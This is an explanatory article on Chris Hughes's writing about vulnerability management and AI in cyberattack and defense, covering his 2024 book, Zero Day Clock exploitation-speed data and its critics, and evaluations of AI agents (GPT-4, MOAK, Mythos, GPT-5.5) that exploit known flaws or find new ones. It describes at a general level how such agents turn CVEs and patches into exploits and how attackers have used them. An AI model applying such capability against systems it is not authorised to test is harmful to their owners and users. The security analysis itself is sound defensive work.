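# Chris Hughes on AI in Cyber Defense and Cyberattack

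## Chris Hughes and the 2024 book on vulnerability management

Chris Hughes is a US cybersecurity practitioner and author who runs Resilient Cyber, a weekly newsletter and a podcast on software security. Much of Hughes's recent work is about how artificial intelligence (AI) helps people break into computer systems and how defenders could use it. That work builds on an older subject, vulnerability management, which means tracking the weaknesses in an organization's software and deciding which to repair. Hughes set out a position on it in *Effective Vulnerability Management* (2024), written with Nikki Robinson, a security architect with doctorates in cybersecurity and human factors.

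Hughes served in the US Air Force and worked as a civil servant for the Navy and for FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services. Hughes also co-founded Aquia, a cloud computing and cybersecurity consultancy. Aquia (2023) announced in May that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defense of US civilian government networks, had picked Hughes as one of its first Cyber Innovation Fellows. The program brings in private-sector specialists to work with the agency's technical teams. When the book came out in April 2024, Hughes was president of Aquia and chief security adviser to the startup Endor Labs, according to the author note in Hughes and Robinson.

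In January 2026 Hughes announced a move into AI security, as vice president of security strategy at Zenity, to the more than 31,000 subscribers of Resilient Cyber (2026). Zenity sells protection for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take a series of steps toward a goal. Zenity's profile page *Chris Hughes* still listed the post in May 2026 and put the CISA fellowship in the past tense. In November the Cloud Security Alliance's profile *Chris Hughes* listed only "Founder, Resilient Cyber", so it is unclear whether the Zenity post lasted to the end of the year. The post gave Hughes a commercial interest in how much companies worry about AI agents, which is relevant to the writing from 2026 but not to the book.

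### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a method that uses it. Most vulnerabilities begin as programming mistakes and go unnoticed until the software's maker, an outside researcher or an attacker finds them. If the finder reports the flaw, the maker normally writes a patch, and the flaw gets a numbered entry in a public catalog, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The US National Vulnerability Database republishes these entries with more detail.

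A case from Hughes's newsletter illustrates the parts of vulnerability management. The security firm Cyera publicized a flaw in n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, that let attackers take over copies running on a company's own machines. The flaw, CVE-2026-21858, has a severity score of 10.0 out of 10 and affected an estimated 100,000 servers. Upgrading to version 1.121.0 or later fixed it. A company that read the notice first had to find out whether it ran n8n and on which machines, then decide how urgent the upgrade was, test it and install it. Removing a vulnerability this way is called remediation. If a patch has to wait, a compensating control, such as a firewall rule, can block the attack while the flaw remains.

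*The Signatories*, part of the Zero Day Clock website, which tracks how fast attackers move, describes a seven-step life cycle for a software flaw. Defenders remain exposed even after a patch is released, until organizations install it in the last step. Attackers can start exploiting the flaw at any point in the cycle. If they start before the flaw is public, or on the same day, it is a zero-day. Otherwise, the time from disclosure to the first known exploitation is called the time to exploit.

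A large organization has far more open vulnerabilities than it can repair at once, and three public resources help it rank them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades severity from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker could reach and use the flaw with how much damage would follow, and 9.0 or more counts as critical. The score does not predict whether anyone will exploit the flaw, and attackers may never use one that scores 9.8. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days, regardless of how much damage that would do.

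A KEV ("known exploited vulnerabilities") list records vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. CISA began its list in November 2021, and federal civilian agencies must fix the vulnerabilities on it by set dates. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a broader list, based on decoy machines that log attacks, network monitoring and vendors' advisories. An entry on either list is strong evidence that a vulnerability is dangerous, but it appears only after someone has been attacked. Absence from the lists is weaker evidence of safety, because nobody sees every attack.

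### The argument and its figures

The National Vulnerability Database grew from a few hundred entries in the 1990s to over 190,000 in 2022, and organizations' backlogs of unrepaired vulnerabilities grew with it. Hughes and Robinson write that defenders "simply cannot keep up". But of the more than 25,000 vulnerabilities published in 2022, attackers are known to have exploited less than 1 percent, or fewer than about 250, and any one company would run only some of the affected software. Effort spent on the other 99 percent did little to improve security. They conclude that an organization should choose what to repair by the likelihood of exploitation, using EPSS and the KEV lists as guides, rather than by severity.

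The introduction gives no source for the 1 percent figure, but other data suggest it is roughly right. Zero Day Clock counts a little over 3,500 vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation among roughly 235,000 published since 2018, or about 1.5 percent. At that rate, about 375 of the 2022 total would be exploited. The difference can be explained by the website's inclusion of VulnCheck's broader list and by flaws that are first attacked years after publication. Both figures are minimums because they exclude undetected exploitation. Even if the true share were several times higher, it would still make sense to choose which vulnerabilities to fix.

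The evidence on backlogs is shakier. Hughes and Robinson cite a 2022 Ponemon Institute survey, *The State of Vulnerability Management in DevSecOps*, in which 66 percent of respondents had a backlog of more than 100,000 vulnerabilities and could patch less than half of them. SecurityWeek reported that Rezilion, a vulnerability management company, commissioned the survey. Such companies gain when backlogs look unmanageable. The institute wrote to 16,510 practitioners and used 634 replies, a response rate of 3.8 percent.

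The 66 percent figure is also misreported. The institute asked about the size of the backlog only if respondents said their organization had one, and 47 percent did. Two-thirds of that group is about 31 percent of the whole sample, so perhaps 200 people reported more than 100,000 open vulnerabilities. The institute's own summary gives the figure as 66 percent of "participants in this research", and the book repeats the error. The claim about patching is better supported, since those with a backlog had remediated 46 percent of it on average.

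The two sets of numbers also measure different things. The average backlog in the survey was about 1.1 million, several times the number of CVEs that existed then, so it must include the same flaw once for each machine or application that has it. A backlog of 100,000 entries might contain only a few thousand distinct flaws, and one upgrade can clear many entries.

With that allowance made, the survey shows why selection appeals. Respondents estimated that a single vulnerability in a running system takes about 29 minutes to detect, 28 to prioritize and 29 to remediate. At that pace, 100,000 entries would take one person around 70 years of full-time work. Prioritizing alone would take more than 20, which is a good reason to use a published score for the first sort. Yet 30 percent of respondents gave the CVSS score as their main method of ranking, and only 21 percent went by what attackers were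 exploiting. About half agreed that their organization tried to remediate everything because it did not know which flaws posed the most risk, a habit that Hughes and Robinson were writing against.

Their book also raises a problem for its own advice to prioritize vulnerabilities by likely exploitation. A chapter on vulnerability chaining covers attackers who use one flaw to get in and others to move toward something valuable. CVSS and EPSS each rate one vulnerability at a time, so a modest flaw that completes a chain can rank low on both. The authors discuss this as a gap in the industry's scoring. In another chapter, they call the whole process of "patch faster, fix faster" broken and recommend secure-by-design, the principle that makers should ship products with fewer weaknesses so that customers have fewer to prioritize. Prioritizing by likely exploitation is then a way to cope with existing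 software, and the authors do not offer it as a cure.

### Tired people and a six-step model

The tenth chapter of *Effective Vulnerability Management* is about the strain on the people who choose which flaws to fix. Hughes and Robinson complain that older guidance leaves people out, although how they take in information and make decisions affects which flaws an organization identifies, ranks and resolves. Drawing on research by one of the two, the chapter separately covers alert fatigue from too many warnings, decision fatigue from too many choices, and the effort of switching between tasks. The design of dashboards and reports can increase or reduce this strain. Help Net Security's 2025 review counted this attention to people among the book's strengths.

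This relates directly to the backlog argument, because an analyst facing thousands of findings all labeled "critical" will begin to skim and may miss the one that matters. A shorter list, ranked by likely exploitation, saves machine time, maintenance windows and attention. In a small team, attention is probably the scarcest of these.

The last chapter arranges the advice as a maturity model, a sequence of stages through which an organization can build up its program:

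1. Asset management
2. Secure configuration
3. Continuous monitoring
4. Automated vulnerability management
5. Integrating human factors
6. Vulnerability threat intelligence

The order begins sensibly, since a company cannot patch a server it doesn't know it has. Automation is step 4 and human factors are step 5. The automation in the book is conventional. Its chapter on continuous vulnerability management follows a checklist from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The automated items on the checklist are patching operating systems and applications and scanning internal and internet-facing systems. An earlier chapter compares automated and manual patching and has a section on the risks of automated patching.

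It is odder that threat intelligence, knowledge of what attackers are doing, comes last, because the book's main argument depends on it. In practice, the KEV lists and EPSS give a beginner some of this knowledge for free, long before the organization could run its own intelligence program.

### AI in the book

AI is almost absent from the book. None of the twelve chapter titles or the subheadings listed under them mentions it. The introduction lists pressures on defenders, from cloud computing to the shortage of skilled staff, but does not mention AI, and neither do the opening pages of the chapters on asset management and the human element. The only reference in the front matter is in the foreword by Ron Gula, who co-founded the vulnerability-scanning company Tenable. Gula lists technologies that arrived between 2000 and 2020, such as Wi-Fi and mobile devices, and adds that "now we are grappling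 with implementing artificial intelligence (AI)". He treats AI as another technology for organizations to install and secure, not as a tool for attackers or defenders.

The book may mention AI somewhere further inside its 288 pages, but a sustained argument about it would almost certainly have had a heading. Hughes's later comments on the subject appear in the newsletter and other work. The timing partly explains the gap, since Gula describes the state of the field "as of late 2023" in the foreword.

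### What the advice depends on

Three assumptions hold the book's advice together, and AI puts pressure on each.

The first is that attackers exploit few flaws. One reason is that writing a reliable exploit has taken skill and time. If AI makes exploits easier to write, the share of flaws that attackers exploit could rise. Caleb Sima, a security executive and Zero Day Clock signatory, imagines it going from under 5 percent to 60 percent. Sima offers no evidence for the 60 percent figure, and one reason to doubt it is that an attacker who already has a working way into thousands of companies gains little from a second. Even at a constant share, the number of exploited flaws can grow as more flaws are reported. Hughes noted in Resilient Cyber that more than 48,000 CVEs appeared in 2025, nearly twice the 2022 figure. One percent of those would be about 480 exploited flaws. Hughes drew the same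 conclusion as in the book: "Prioritization is the only way to survive 2026 and beyond".

Choosing also takes time. Respondents to the Ponemon Institute survey needed about six weeks on average to patch a critical or high-risk vulnerability after detecting it. That delay is tolerable if attackers are also slow, but much less so if the time to exploit falls to days or hours. A KEV entry helps everyone except the early victims, who are the majority when attacks come all at once. Manish Bhatt of Amazon, another Zero Day Clock signatory, writes, "Every vulnerability scoring framework assumes defenders have time to prioritize". Hughes is also a signatory, which is slightly at odds with the line about prioritization.

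Finally, the book assumes that people make the choice. This was a fair description in 2022, when only about a quarter of the institute's respondents automated the ranking of flaws (56 percent used automation in vulnerability management, and 47 percent of those used it for ranking). The chapter on fatigue applies only if a person reads the list. If AI agents ranked the flaws and installed the patches, fewer people would tire of reading findings, but someone would have to decide how far to trust the agents with a running system.

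## The evidence that known flaws are exploited faster, 2024 to mid-2026

Hughes uses laboratory tests and records of real attacks to show that defenders are losing the time to choose. The tests measure whether an AI model can turn a published flaw into a working exploit, while the records show how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it is published, whatever tools they use. Hughes often cites the two together, but only the tests are directly about AI.

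### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

The oldest test comes from Daniel Kang's research group. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 publicly known flaws that slow-moving organizations might not have patched. All were in open-source software, which the researchers could run in isolation, and 8 were rated high or critical in severity. The researchers then wrote a simple 91-line agent that let a language model browse the web, run commands and write files.

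Given a description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87 percent. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two standard security tools exploited none. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those, so memorized training data does not explain the result. The agent could search the web for write-ups of the flaw it was attacking, which might explain part of its success.

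In Resilient Cyber, Hughes quotes the 87 percent figure and a cost of $8.80 per exploit. The percentage counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts worked 40 percent of the time and cost $3.52 each, which gives $8.80 per success. The researchers put the cost of a human expert at $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. That estimate is probably far too low for a hard flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a 2017 finding that experts took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit.

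Murphy and Stone also argue that the price matters because a shortage of skilled attackers, more than any shortage of weak targets, has held down the number of attacks. Many companies neglect security and get away with it because attackers don't think they are worth the trouble. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. If exploits become cheap, attackers can afford to go after such companies too.

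Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right weakness in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one, or 7 percent of the total. In 2024, then, the model could exploit a flaw that someone else had found and described, but could rarely do so without a description. Hughes's first account correctly refers to known flaws. A later article, Resilient Cyber's *Why Vulnerability Management Has to Become Autonomous*, credits AI agents with an 87 percent success rate in "identifying and exploiting" flaws. This is wrong about identifying, because the 87 percent rate was for flaws already described to the model.

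### MOAK

By 2026 the models were much stronger. MOAK, short for "Mother of All KEVs", is a system of five AI agents built by Niv Hoffman and Yair Saban, who co-founded a security startup. It exploited 174 of 178 flaws from CISA's KEV list, or 98 percent, without human intervention. CyCognito, a security company, lists Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, both publicly available, among the models they used.

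The system had some help. According to the interview notes in Resilient Cyber's *Exploited in Minutes*, a person supplied only a CVE number, and the agents did not download ready-made exploit code. But anyone can use a CVE number to look up the public description, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4's 87 percent, not its 7 percent. The agents could also test their exploits on a live copy of the vulnerable software. It contained a hidden flag that only a successful attack could reach, which confirmed when an exploit worked.

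Hughes's two accounts of the speed differ. The article on autonomous vulnerability management gives 21 minutes as the average per flaw, while the interview notes give it as the time MOAK took on one flaw, in the web framework React. Both could be true, but the claim about one flaw is closer to its source and so safer to repeat.

It is also unclear how far the 98 percent would carry over to other flaws. CISA's list had more than 1,500 entries by then, and neither article explains how Hoffman and Saban picked 178 of them. A working method of attack already existed for every flaw on the list, and discussion of the older ones may have been in the models' training data. No security team was watching the test copies. The rate would probably be lower across all published CVEs, many of which may have no practical exploit.

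For flaws that do have one, the result still suggests that writing the exploit is no longer much of an obstacle. In November 2026 Google reported that attackers had since used an AI framework to turn security patches into exploits without human involvement (Riley 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*), and that they had used it against real targets (Arghire 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). A patch is useful to an attacker because comparing the software before and after it shows where the flaw was. Hughes traces this idea to BinDiff, a comparison tool from 2004, when the work still needed an expert.

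### The Zero Day Clock

Hughes relies mostly on the Zero Day Clock for the speed of real attacks. It was created by Sergej Epp, chief information security officer at the security company Sysdig. As Hughes described it in Resilient Cyber, the Clock used 3,515 pairs, each matching a CVE with evidence of its exploitation, and grouped them by the year in the CVE number. The median time to exploit fell from 771 days for 2018 to 84 days for 2021, 6 days for 2023 and 4 hours for 2024. Attackers exploited most of the 2025 flaws in the data before their official publication.

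Hughes also writes that the time to exploit fell below one year around 2021, one month around 2025 and one week in 2026. These dates make sense only for the Clock's other measure, a trimmed mean, because the median was already under a week for 2023. The trimmed mean leaves out the fastest and slowest 5 percent of each year's cases and averages the rest.

Making the slow cases slower raises a mean but not a median. Suppose attackers exploit 90 of 100 flaws on the day of publication and the other 10 after 600 days. The median is zero. The trimmed mean drops five cases from each end, so it is the average of 85 zeros and five values of 600, or about 33 days. The median is then below even the one-minute mark, while the trimmed mean is still above one month.

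The 4-hour figure is also more precise than the data allow. The CISA and VulnCheck lists supply 81 percent of the Clock's exploitation dates, and Zero Day Clock notes that both record the day but not the hour. "Within about a day" would be a safer reading. The forecast Hughes repeats, that the time will fall to one minute in 2028, has the same problem. Hughes also says the data fit an exponential decay curve, but such a curve never reaches zero, and the Clock's median was already below zero for 2025.

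#### The critique

The most detailed criticism came in March 2026 from Jericho, a blogger who works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database. Jericho begins *Zero Day Clock* with how the site defined the time it measured. The front page defined it as the time from a CVE's disclosure to confirmed exploitation, but another page defined it as the time from public disclosure to an exploit becoming available. Exploit code can be online for months before anyone attacks with it, so the two definitions can give very different times.

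Few people kept systematic records of exploitation in 2018, before either KEV list existed. If attackers used a flaw in 2018 and the first record of it dates from 2021, the Clock shows a three-year delay that never happened. The Clock fills gaps before 2022 with the date when exploit code appeared, which is a different event from exploitation. Some unknown part of the 771 days is therefore due to how exploitation was recorded.

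Jericho's third complaint is that a CVE is often published after the flaw was actually disclosed. Suppose a software maker announces a flaw on March 1, attackers use it on March 5, and the CVE entry appears on March 10. The attack came four days after disclosure, but the Clock records it as minus five days and counts the flaw as a zero-day. For 2024, the Clock counted 320 zero-days and VulnDB counted 89. VulnDB lists more exploited flaws overall than VulnCheck does, so thin coverage probably doesn't explain its lower number.

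Jericho has an interest here, since VulnDB sells the more careful dates the post recommends. Jericho also concedes that the suspected skew is nearly impossible to prove without the Clock's raw data, and that AI could still cut the time needed to write exploits. But the point about dates is sound, and it directly affects the most alarming figure Hughes takes from the Clock, a zero-day share of 67.2 percent for 2026.

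By June 2026, Zero Day Clock had addressed part of this. The site now gave one definition of the interval it measured, from publication in the National Vulnerability Database to the first confirmed sign of exploitation, and included instructions for reproducing each chart. It also listed late CVE publication among its limitations. But the interval still starts at the database's publication date, so the March 10 problem remains.

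#### Exploits that have not happened yet

The site also admits to a bias that would make attackers seem faster even if nothing had changed. Statisticians call it right-censoring: the slow cases from recent years are missing because they are still in the future. Suppose that in every year attackers eventually exploit ten flaws, four of them after 3 days, three after 200 days and three after 800 days. An observer who looks in June 2026 sees this:

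| Time to first exploitation | Flaws from 2018 seen so far | Flaws from 2026 seen so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4 | 4 |
| 200 days | 3 | 0 |
| 800 days | 3 | 0 |
| **Median** | **200 days** | **3 days** |

The median falls from 200 days to 3, even though attackers behaved identically in both years. The bias is worst for 2025 and 2026 but can also affect earlier years. Flaws from 2024 had been public for less than 771 days when Hughes wrote, and half of the flaws from 2018 may have taken longer than that to be exploited. A fairer chart would give every year the same window, for example by counting only exploits within 90 days of a flaw's publication.

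#### What other records show

Other data also show attacks coming sooner, but the size of the change differs. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimated a mean time to exploit of 63 days for 2018, less than a tenth of the Clock's median. According to Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026), Mandiant's estimate fell below zero in 2024 and reached minus seven days in 2025. The mean can be negative because some attacks begin weeks before disclosure. Both sources end below zero, but Mandiant's estimate fell by about 70 days and the Clock's by more than 770.

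Hughes cites as corroboration a VulnCheck finding that attackers exploited nearly 30 percent of the flaws on CISA's list on or before the day the CVE appeared. That is less than half the Clock's share for 2026, and closer to its 37 percent for all years together. VentureBeat describes two individual cases from 2026. Attackers exploited a flaw in the programming tool Langflow about 20 hours after disclosure, when no exploit code was public, and one in another tool, Marimo, after about 10 hours.

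AI cannot have caused most of the fall that the Clock reports. The median had already fallen 89 percent, from 771 days to 84, for flaws from 2021. GPT-3.5, released after that, could not exploit any of the flaws in the test by Fang and colleagues. Better records, more organized attackers and the biases above are more likely explanations for the fall in those years. AI could account for some of the later fall, from 84 days to less than one, but the Clock does not record what tools attackers used.

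### Four hours and 43 days

In the article on autonomous vulnerability management, Hughes compares the Clock's 4 hours with the median of 43 days that organizations take to fix flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls, which sit between a company's network and the internet. He writes that the two numbers "tell the whole story" of why exploitation has become the main way attackers get in. The article also promotes a product from Zafran, a partner of the newsletter.

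The 43-day figure comes from the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which summarizes Verizon's annual study of data breaches. It is the median time to fully resolve flaws on CISA's KEV list, up from 32 days a year earlier, and does not refer to edge devices. Organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent.

Hughes adds that organizations fixed only 54 percent of the edge-device flaws within a year. That number appears in the 2025 edition, which ASIS International quotes. Tenable, which supplied data for that edition, counts only 17 CVEs in the edge-device set. Hughes seems to have combined a new median with an old percentage. The mistake weakens Hughes's argument, since 26 percent is much worse than 54.

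Even with the right label, the two figures do not compare well. The 4 hours runs from a flaw's publication to the first recorded attack on anyone, and it covers only flaws from 2024 that attackers exploited. A passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) indicates that the 43 days starts when an organization detects a flaw. It ends when the organization has fully patched the flaw. This figure covers the year to October 2025 and can include flaws many years old.

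Suppose a thousand companies run the same product. Attackers hit one of them after 4 hours and 20 more in the first month, and a typical company finishes patching on day 43. Most of the thousand patch late without being attacked. Their danger depends on how quickly attacks spread from the first victim to the rest, which neither the 4-hour nor the 43-day figure measures.

Verizon's other findings support Hughes better. Of the breaches, 31 percent began with an exploited vulnerability, 16 percent with phishing, and 13 percent with stolen or misused passwords, so Hughes is right that exploitation was nearly twice as common as phishing. But Help Net Security points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, and blames slow and incomplete patching instead. Attackers were already using AI by then, but mostly for familiar techniques. Less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted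 malware that Verizon observed used techniques with at most one known earlier example.

Patching slowed mainly because there was more to patch. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that in the records the security company Qualys supplied for the study, the number of cases of a KEV-listed flaw on a machine rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million across four yearly reporting cycles. The median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. Verizon's figure is much longer, at 43 days, probably because Qualys counts each case separately while Verizon waits until an organization has dealt with all of them. Qualys sells software for automating this work and concludes that companies need more automation. The growing workload is a stronger argument for that than the 4-hour figure, because it does not depend on when the first attack came.

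### Verifier's Law

Epp theorizes that AI should help attackers more than defenders, at least at first, because it improves fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epp calls this Verifier's Law. An attacker who runs an exploit learns at once whether it worked. A defender who asks whether an alert is real, or whether a system is secure, may wait a long time for an unclear answer. An AI system that gets quick, definite feedback can try again, and its developers can use the same feedback to train it.

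Both laboratory tests fit the theory. GPT-4 succeeded on 40 percent of single attempts, but with five attempts at each flaw it succeeded on 87 percent of the flaws. Extra attempts help an attacker only if success is easy to recognize, and MOAK's hidden flag allowed success to be checked automatically. Hoffman and Saban similarly describe exploitation as engineering with a feedback loop.

The law applies less well to a whole attack. An attacker can easily check an exploit on a private copy of the software, but a failed attempt on a real company's server may crash the server or set off an alarm. Once inside, an intruder has to find something valuable and stay unnoticed, and cannot easily tell whether anyone is watching. Defenders also have some easy checks. A team that already has a working exploit can rerun it after patching to see whether it fails.

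Checking that the patch has not broken anything else takes the most work. Hughes replies to Epp in Resilient Cyber that this work can be reduced, so the attackers' advantage "doesn't have to be permanent". AI could write patches and help test them, including with regression tests, which check that a change has not broken existing features. Hughes calls this an engineering problem and admits that "we're not there yet", since people still have to judge whether a fix is safe to install.

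The reply is plausible for software with thorough tests, where a machine can run thousands of checks overnight. It is less plausible for old hospital or factory systems that have few tests and that staff are afraid to restart. Even if testing becomes fast, a company may still have to wait for a maintenance window or a manager's approval. Hughes cites an average of 20 days to test and deploy a patch, and faster testing would shorten only part of that.

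## AI that finds unknown flaws, and who may use it, April to December 2026

In early April 2026, Hughes turned to flaws that nobody had reported yet, which attackers can exploit without the warning that a published flaw gives, in an article known as "Vulnpocalypse" in Resilient Cyber (2026). Hughes took it as settled that AI can find these flaws, but questioned whether people could fix them before attackers found them too. Hughes thought defenders were losing.

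Experts used to take a long time to find serious flaws in code, which limited how many they found. Hughes argues that AI makes the search faster and cheaper, but people still have to fix the flaws. He worries most about open-source software, which nearly all commercial products contain and which volunteers often maintain. In a Tidelift survey he cites, 60 percent of maintainers were unpaid, and 61 percent of those worked alone.

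### cURL and OpenSSL

cURL is a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. In January 2026 its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, closed the project's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws. Too many were using AI to send in detailed reports of flaws that did not exist. Yet Stenberg also credits AI-assisted tools with helping to fix more than 100 real bugs. The researcher Joshua Rogers had run such tools over cURL's code and checked the results before submitting any.

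Hughes presents this as the result of AI improving, but Rogers's checking probably mattered as much, since people seeking bounties had little reason to check.

Better reports made more work for maintainers, who could no longer close most of them as invented. In late May, Resilient Cyber summarized "The Pressure", a post by Stenberg about cURL. The project was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, and most were now careful and detailed. Halfway through a release cycle, it had already confirmed 12 vulnerabilities. This is some of the best evidence for Hughes's argument, because it comes from the person doing the repairs.

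Hughes's other main case is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE, a company that built an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, found all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in January 2026. Some had been in the code for decades, despite repeated audits. Hughes's wider tally is inconsistent, since it credits AISLE with 13 of the 14 flaws in that release and an earlier one, but also with 15 in total. The figure of 12 is consistent across Hughes's articles.

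### The UK tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could search their own software first.

The most careful outside evidence on Mythos comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its tests include 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Resilient Cyber reported that no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of them. Two weeks later the institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4 percent against 68.6 percent for Mythos. The two Mythos scores appear to come from separate evaluations, so only the lower one is comparable with GPT-5.5's score.

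A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. GPT-5.5 finished it in 1 of 10. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Ten attempts each are too few to say whether Mythos or GPT-5.5 is better.

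The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Hughes quotes this caveat, then adds that real companies have so many misconfigured systems and unread alerts that the models probably wouldn't struggle there either. That is plausible for a neglected network, but the tests did not measure it.

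Another benchmark shows that a model's success at exploiting flaws depends heavily on the target. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built ExploitGym from 898 real vulnerabilities, including some in the Linux kernel and in V8, Google's JavaScript engine. Mythos exploited 157 of them, or 17.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. MOAK's 98 percent came from weaker models, but on flaws that attackers had already exploited.

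### What Glasswing found, and what people fixed

Anthropic published Glasswing's first results on May 22, and Hughes went through them three days later in Resilient Cyber's *The Receipts Are In*. Roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Separately, Anthropic had run Mythos over more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table tracks the flaws found in those projects from discovery to patch. The last two figures in the right-hand column come from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

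| Open-source flaws, as of May 22 | High or critical | All severities |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Mythos | 6,202 (estimated) | 23,019 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 |

Hughes reads the numbers as confirmation that repair is the bottleneck, because fewer than 15 percent of the reported serious flaws had a patch. But the larger drop came before reporting, since 5,672 of the 6,202 suspected serious flaws had not reached a maintainer. People first had to check them, and Anthropic was limiting the pace of its reports. Even so, some maintainers asked it to slow down.

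The count of 75 is also a snapshot from May 22. Patches took two weeks on average, so a flaw reported in mid-May would often still have been open then, even if its maintainer was working at normal speed. Maintainers seem to have started with the worst flaws. If both columns cover the same reports, maintainers had patched 14 percent of the serious flaws and about 2 percent of the rest.

Independent security firms checked 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6 percent as real and 62.4 percent as high or critical in severity. Hughes doubts that these rates hold for all 23,019 findings, or for other kinds of software. A Contrast Labs test, which Hughes reported that same week, supports his doubt. Three AI scanning methods produced 59 findings in business software, but only 3 appeared in the results of all three methods. The lab estimated that sorting the findings from a $315 scan would cost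 $128,000, not including fixes.

Repairs went much faster where an organization owned the code and paid its engineers. Mozilla's Firefox 150 release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Companies using another Anthropic product, Claude Security, patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Hughes accepts that the difference comes from resources and incentives. The bottleneck is therefore worst in volunteer projects, and funding for maintainers could ease it.

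### Doubts about the discoveries

Hughes also relayed criticism of Mythos. In April, Resilient Cyber reported that VulnCheck could tie only one CVE directly to Glasswing, an old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The count was low partly because finders commonly give maintainers up to 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Hughes recounts in Resilient Cyber's *The Bottleneck Was Never Finding the Bugs* that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck later found about 80 related flaws. Anthropic's public record listed 27, and several entries had passed their disclosure deadlines. Garrity wanted Anthropic to keep the record up to date and did not dispute the underlying work.

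The company Rival Security raised a separate objection about the FreeBSD flaw. The faulty function matched one that had caused a flaw elsewhere, which developers patched in 2007, and the old code was in Mythos's training data. Hughes's newsletter Resilient Cyber describes this as Mythos finding a CVE it had been trained on. That overstates the objection, because Mythos seems to have recognized an old mistake in a new place. The finding is less original than the publicity implied, but the flaw was still unpatched in FreeBSD, and human researchers also find flaws this way.

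Mythos did less well in Stenberg's own trial. It listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed in cURL's 178,000 lines of code, but three were issues already covered in the documentation, one was an ordinary bug, and only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was more advanced than existing tools. However, those tools had already found 200 to 300 issues in cURL, so the easier flaws were probably gone. The result is therefore better evidence of cURL's condition than of what Mythos would find in code that nobody had searched with AI.

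The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. GPT-5.5's scores in the UK tests partly support him. He also objects that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its numbers. The firms' review of 1,752 findings helps address this objection, but it leaves more than 90 percent of the total unexamined.

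### What attackers have done with it

The clearest case of attackers using this capability outside tests came in May 2026, when Google's threat intelligence team said with high confidence that attackers had used an AI model to discover a zero-day and build an exploit for it. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Hughes calls it the first AI-generated zero-day exploit "used in the wild", but he names no victims, so the attackers may not have broken into anything with it. Google also described a North Korean group sending thousands of prompts to a model to analyze known flaws and test exploits.

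Defenders were using the same ability. That month, Resilient Cyber reported that Microsoft's MDASH, a system of more than 100 AI agents, had found 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication code. Four were critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. Some of the agents debate whether a suspected flaw is exploitable, and others try to confirm it by building an input that triggers it.

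Records of real attacks show no surge so far. Garrity told Hughes that the CISA and VulnCheck lists were recording similar numbers of exploited flaws from year to year. One reason is that attackers already have more targets than they need. Another is that people can count only the exploitation they observe, so a steady number could hide some growth. Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, likewise sees no rise in attackers' success, which was already high.

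In *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Justin Elze complains that security people fixate on impressive bug finding and forget how organizations get compromised. Verizon's finding that attackers most often got in by exploiting vulnerabilities complicates his argument, although the attackers relied mostly on familiar techniques.

### More CVEs, but not more danger

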